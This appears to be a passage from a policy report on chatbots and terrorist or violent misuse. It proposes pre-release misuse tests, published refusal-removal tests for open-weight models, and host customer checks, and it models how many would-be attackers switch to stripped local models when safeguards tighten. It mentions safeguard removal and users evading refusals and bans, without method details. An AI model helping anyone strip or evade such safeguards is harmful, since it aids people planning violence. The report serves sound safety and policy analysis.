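Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test separately for terrorist misuse before release, instead of assuming that tests on hacking and chemical or biological weapons cover it. Heath agrees, and finds that none of the main risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treats terrorism as a distinct risk, though OpenAI's lists terrorists among the people who might seek weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI still measured extremist content, according to its document on GPT-5.5, and Anthropic tested extremist scenarios on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Neither company defines extremism there, so an outsider can't tell what a good result means. Heath consults for both companies as a tester and runs a start-up that works on evaluations, so he has his own interests in the issue.

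Tech Against Terrorism paid for its 27-model pilot itself, and a large developer could run something similar for very little money. That weakens the objection that terrorists' use of AI is still mostly improvised and adds little, so the money would do more good elsewhere. Heath also mentions two earlier academic tests, one with 2,250 requests and another with 3,840, which both found meaningful rates of failure. Neither became a regular exercise, so nobody can use them to compare this year's models with last year's.

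The word "terrorism" is the more serious problem. If developers adopted a definition like the one in Canada's bill, their tests would leave out attackers with a personal grudge and probably many school shooters. A category for planning violent attacks, whatever the motive, would cover both groups with mostly the same questions. *Killer Apps* and the NCITE demonstration show why the tests should cover long conversations and encouragement as well as refusals.

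### A removal test before publication

Second, Hadley proposes that developers try to remove the refusals from their own model before releasing the weights, and publish the results. He knows of no developer that has done this for a major release. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss came close, but it covered only biology and hacking.

Every open-weight model would probably fail a test of whether removal is possible. If developers could not publish a model that failed, the rule would amount to a ban on open weights, which Hadley says he doesn't want. Without any consequence for failing, developers would publish the same sentence each time.

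The test becomes informative if the developer also measures what the model can do with its safeguards removed, as in a worst-case test for violent planning. A legislator could require developers to publish the scores but withhold the method and the answers, because those details would help people plan violence.

A law like this would bind only developers within reach of the country that passed it. Moonshot publishes weights from Beijing, and people everywhere can download them. The EU has the best chance of influencing foreign developers, because the duties it imposes apply to models offered in its market and its AI Office can demand access and impose fines.

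### Customer checks by hosts

Hadley also wants legal obligations for companies further along the chain, especially those that run models for others. A host would have to check the identity of any customer running a stripped model at scale. As a partial precedent, the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers.

A host's duty should depend on whether it runs the customer's model or only rents out machines. A company that runs the model can send it a short set of test requests to see whether it still refuses harmful ones, so it should be required to do that. A company that only rents out hardware would have to look into a customer's private work to inspect the model, so it should instead check customers' identities and respond to credible complaints.

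Privacy is a reason to keep the duty narrow. A hospital that runs an ordinary open model for its own staff should not have to justify that to a regulator. Checks that apply only to customers who offer a stripped model to the public would affect few businesses, since the Drexel study found only one such model on OpenRouter. For the same reason, they would prevent little today. They would mostly help to stop a market from growing, because a seller who cannot find a reputable host has to use a worse or more expensive one.

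Some sellers would move to a country without such rules. Like the state laws, the checks would do little about small models.

### Who answers for a stripped model at home

Suppose a man downloads a copy of a small open-weight model with its refusals removed, and it helps him plan to kill his manager. The EU AI Act required the original developer to publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, and may have required some documentation too. It didn't require the developer to test what the model would do without its refusals. California's law doesn't apply to a model that small.

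The person who removed the refusals probably has no duties under these laws either. The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its developer only if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 8B, that would be more than 2 × 10^23 calculations, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

EU rules require platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an order from the authorities. Like the content policy of the model repository Hugging Face, that rule is much easier to apply to a manual than to a file of model weights. Under Canada's bill, the cabinet could create a category of online services that included repositories, but only if those services posed a significant risk to children, and any duties would cover transparency and children's safety.

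The EU Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the man planning the murder would answer under ordinary criminal law, as he would if he had not used AI. How early he becomes liable depends on the country. In the UK, collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist can be a crime before there is any plan, though a purely personal grudge is not terrorism. American law generally requires more than research, and prosecutors might need to show that he had taken a substantial step towards the killing. They could not charge him with conspiring with a chatbot, because a conspiracy needs another person.

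Criminal law can punish someone who plans violence with a downloaded model only if the plan is discovered, and nobody is monitoring his conversation. If legislators want to hold anyone else responsible for the model, the uploader and the repository are the most likely candidates, since both still control whether other people can download it. None of the laws in the table imposes a duty on popular uploaders, though such a duty would not need to cover many people, because a handful of accounts supply most of the downloads.

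## Estimating the net effect of a deployment choice

Suppose a government could make a lightly moderated chatbot adopt a strict one's safeguards. Some people planning violence would get less help, but others might switch to a model with its safeguards removed, running on their own computers. This switch to a less restricted chatbot is called displacement, and a simple mathematical model can show how much of it would cancel the benefit.

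### Counting the people who get help

The model multiplies three numbers for each deployment and adds up the results:

people helped and not stopped = sum over deployments of (people with violent intent who use it) × (chance that it gives usable help) × (1 − chance that the operator acts in time)

The chance that a user gets usable help depends on how often the model complies, how good its answers are and how often users keep trying. The operator acts in time if it bans or reports the user before they can use the help.

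Every input below is invented to show the method. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that risk assessments usually leave their assumptions about attackers' skill, money and time unstated. Writing these assumptions down lets a critic change one and see whether the conclusion still holds.

| Deployment | People | Chance of usable help | Chance the operator acts in time | Helped and not stopped |
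|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict hosted chatbot | 600 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 144 |
| Lightly moderated chatbot | 350 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 299 |
| Stripped model on a private computer | 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 493 |

The last two chances combine into a single rate for each deployment: 0.24 for the strict chatbot, 0.855 for the lightly moderated one and 1 for the stripped model.

### Tightening the lightly moderated chatbot

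If the lightly moderated chatbot adopts the strict one's safeguards and nobody moves, the total falls from 493 to 278. If 20% of its users (70 people) move to the stripped model, the total is about 331, which is still a large improvement. The share of users who would have to move before tightening stopped paying is

(rate before − rate after) / (rate on the stripped model − rate after) = (0.855 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 81%

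The share is so high because the lightly moderated chatbot was already helping nearly everyone. A person who moves gains little extra help, while each person who stays loses a lot. The formula does not include the number of people on each deployment, so judging whether tightening helps does not require knowing how many people are planning violence.

Changing the other inputs matters more.

| Change to the invented inputs | Share who must move before tightening stops paying |
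|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| The strict safeguards include no action by the operator | 79% |
| Help from the stripped model is worth 0.6 as much | Tightening pays even if everyone moves |
| Help from the stripped model counts 1.5 times as much, because it also encourages users | 49% |
| The lightly moderated chatbot gave usable help only half the time | 31% |
| The strict chatbot tightens further instead, to 0.2 for help and 0.3 for action | 12% |

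The last row shows a problem for a company that is already careful. Its extra safeguards remove only a little more help, so losing a few users to stripped models cancels the gain. Displacement is therefore a weak objection to fixing the worst chatbots, but a much stronger one to reducing the small remaining risk in the best.

The estimate also assumes that people who leave go to a stripped model, but they might choose another lightly moderated chatbot instead. If everyone did, the total would return to 493, so the effort would be wasted but harmless. This is a reason to apply the same rules to all such chatbots at once.

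### When a new open release raises the total

Suppose a developer publishes a model, someone removes its safeguards, and 60 people leave the strict chatbot for the stripped copy. Each person's rate rises from 0.24 to 1, so the total rises by about 46, to 539. If the same 60 people had come from the lightly moderated chatbot, the total would have risen by only about 9.

A release raises the total when the rate on the new model is higher than the average rate on the deployments its users leave. That threshold is low for people who leave the strict chatbot. Even an unaltered copy that refuses as often as the strict chatbot would add slightly to the total, because it has no operator to intervene. For people who leave the lightly moderated chatbot, the threshold is 0.855, so a mediocre local model with a rate of 0.6 would lower the total.

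People who had used no chatbot also each add the new model's full rate. Those already running a stripped model may upgrade to the new one. If the old model was worth 0.6 and the new one is worth 0.8, the 50 existing users add 10 to the total by upgrading, even though they still use the same type of chatbot.

### Hardware, skill and convenience

Hardware does little to stop people from running a small model locally, but larger models need more expensive machines. *LLMersion* (2026) cites new entry-level laptops at about $227 and user reports that a 3-billion-parameter model runs at about reading speed on machines of that class. A hardware table in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), with prices from March 2026, compares four computers. Only the two costing £4,200 and £6,199 can run a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which needs about 40 gigabytes of memory. *Silicon Showdown*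 (2026) found that models of this size strain even the best consumer graphics card, so users must choose compressed versions or accept slow answers.

Money therefore mostly affects how good the local model is, so the 0.6 in the table matters, and it could be too low. *OpenJarvis* (2026) reports that the best local model came within 3.2 percentage points of the best cloud model, averaged over eight benchmarks. That result depended on software designed for local models. When the researchers put local models into systems built for the cloud, scores fell by 25 to 39 points. This suggests that an ordinary person who downloads a model will get less out of it than an expert would, though none of these results measure help with violence.

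Stripped models are easy to find. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found more than 11,000 uncensored models, one with over 19 million installs. Installing and running one can still be frustrating. In *Open AI in the Wild*, whose data end in January 2025, an enthusiast on a forum for local models called the process "a usability nightmare". The software has probably become easier to use since then.

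The best evidence on how lawbreakers respond to refusals comes from cybercrime. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) examined 97,895 forum discussions from November 2022 to December 2025. From late 2024, users grew frustrated with the safeguards on the main chatbots and increasingly discussed open models that run offline. But they found that those models were much worse, ran slower and needed powerful hardware. The study concludes that safeguards are making large-scale misuse harder for beginners. It also found an active trade in accounts on the main chatbots and requests for help with returning after a ban, so many users apparently still wanted to use those chatbots despite the refusals.

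The people on these forums mostly want money and need working code, whereas someone planning a stabbing may be satisfied with a mediocre answer. Successful criminals may also keep quiet. Still, the known cases of violence fit the same pattern. The Tumbler Ridge shooter used another ChatGPT account after her ban, and former Boko Haram members described getting round refusals on mainstream chatbots.

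### What happened after other bans

Nobody seems to have measured how many people planning violence leave a chatbot when it becomes stricter. Studies of other online restrictions give a rough idea of what might happen.

The most useful one concerns pornography. Since 2023, 25 US states have required adult websites to verify ages. Pornhub blocked everyone in most of those states, while some rivals ignored the law. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 people. Of every 100 hours spent on the leading sites beforehand, 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Of the other 50, users kept 30 by hiding their location, moved 10 to sites that ignored the law and gave up 10. Few users turned to obscure sites.

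If users of the tightened chatbot behaved the same way, 60% would get as much help as before, 20% would move to the stripped model and 20% would give up. The total would then be about 444, compared with 331 if 20% moved and everyone else accepted the new safeguards. People who stay and defeat the safeguards could therefore undermine a restriction more than people who leave, although the operator can at least respond to those who stay.

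Italians reacted similarly when their country blocked ChatGPT in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that searches for tools that hide a user's location rose sharply on the first working day after the ban, then declined over the next three. Searches may have declined because people had regained access or because they had lost interest.

Studies of extremist and hateful communities disagree about how much activity survives a ban:

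- Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. Daily posts fell by 55% in the pro-Trump community r/The_Donald and by 73% in r/Incels, relative to their earlier averages.
- Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, went offline for about six weeks in early 2021. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, found that its users visited similar sites more often, with no significant fall in their overall activity on such sites.
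- Europol, the EU's police agency, organised action against jihadist channels on Telegram in 2018 and 2019. CREST's *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* found that the first effort had only a modest effect, while the second caused a large and lasting drop in activity. Channels created after the first lasted 302 days on average, compared with 14 days after the second, when the pressure continued.
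- A neo-Nazi group with more than 13,000 Telegram subscribers had attracted nearly 1,000 on a new platform when ISD's *Neo-Nazi Accelerationists Seek New Digital Refuge Amid Looming Telegram Crackdown* counted them. That is under 8%, but the move had only recently begun.

The alternatives available to users may explain the difference between Reddit and Parler. Parler's users could go straight to established rivals such as Gab and Rumble, whereas the Reddit communities had to build up new sites. Someone leaving one lightly moderated chatbot for another is in roughly the same position as a Parler user, but moving to a local model takes more effort.

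The comparison has serious limits. Chatbot users can switch more easily than social network users because they don't need anyone else to move with them. But they also have less reason to leave, since a stricter chatbot still helps with homework and recipes, while people on a social network may have lost their whole community. And once someone has downloaded a model, no company or police force can keep up the kind of pressure on it that Europol put on Telegram.

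These studies also count posts and visits, and the few users who move may matter most. The researchers could match some r/The_Donald members to accounts on the new site. Those members had averaged 127 posts each on Reddit over four months, compared with 37 for all members. The toxic share of their posts rose by about a third after the move.

The model can cover the case where the 70 people who leave the lightly moderated chatbot are more likely to attack than the 280 who stay. Each person who moves adds 0.145 to the total and each who stays subtracts 0.615, so tightening would still lower the total unless those who moved were about 17 times as dangerous as those who stayed. For the strict chatbot's extra safeguards, if 5% of users moved, they would only need to be 2.5 times as dangerous as those who stayed to cancel the gain.

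### Measuring the least known input

The share of people who would move to a stripped model is the least certain input, because the company they leave has no record of the move. Testers can measure how often a chatbot helps, and a company could review past cases to work out how often it acts in time. How much a local model would help is also uncertain, but experts could grade its answers.

A study like the one of adult websites could measure how ordinary users respond when a chatbot tightens its rules in some countries before others. Researchers could use a browsing panel to see how many people switch to a rival or visit a site that distributes models. But if one person in 100,000 were planning an attack, a panel of 550,000 would include only five or six plotters. The researchers would have to study a broader group, such as people whose violent requests a chatbot had refused, and assume that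 plotters behave similarly.

Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of comparable hosted models to infer how people misuse downloaded ones. That could show what people ask for, but not how many have left hosted models. Investigators could use seized computers to record when a suspect installed a local model and when a hosted chatbot had last refused or banned him. They could then see whether the refusal or ban led to the installation. A few dozen such cases would be enough to distinguish 10% from 80%, which is all the decision about the lightly moderated chatbot requires. They would not settle whether the strict chatbot should tighten further, because its threshold of 12% is too close to 10%.

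### From people helped to attacks

Most of the 493 people who get help in the example will never attack anyone, and some who do would have attacked without it. Estimating how many attacks the help causes therefore requires an estimate of uplift.

Suppose each of the 1,000 people has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack without a chatbot's help and a 2% chance with it, and that timely action by the operator always prevents the attack. The original arrangement would lead to about 13.6 attacks. Tightening moderation of the lightly moderated chatbot would reduce this to about 10.9 if nobody switched chatbots. About 215 fewer people would get help, but the number of attacks would fall by less than three.

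Counting the people helped also gives a refusal and a call to the police equal value. A man whose chatbot refuses to help may still take a knife to his manager's office, while police who reach him in time may stop him even if the chatbot helped him. If help made no difference, so that everyone had a 1% chance of attacking, tightening would still reduce the expected number of attacks from about 8.6 to 8.1, only because the operator would act more often. Closing an account would not count as acting in time here, because a banned user can still attack.
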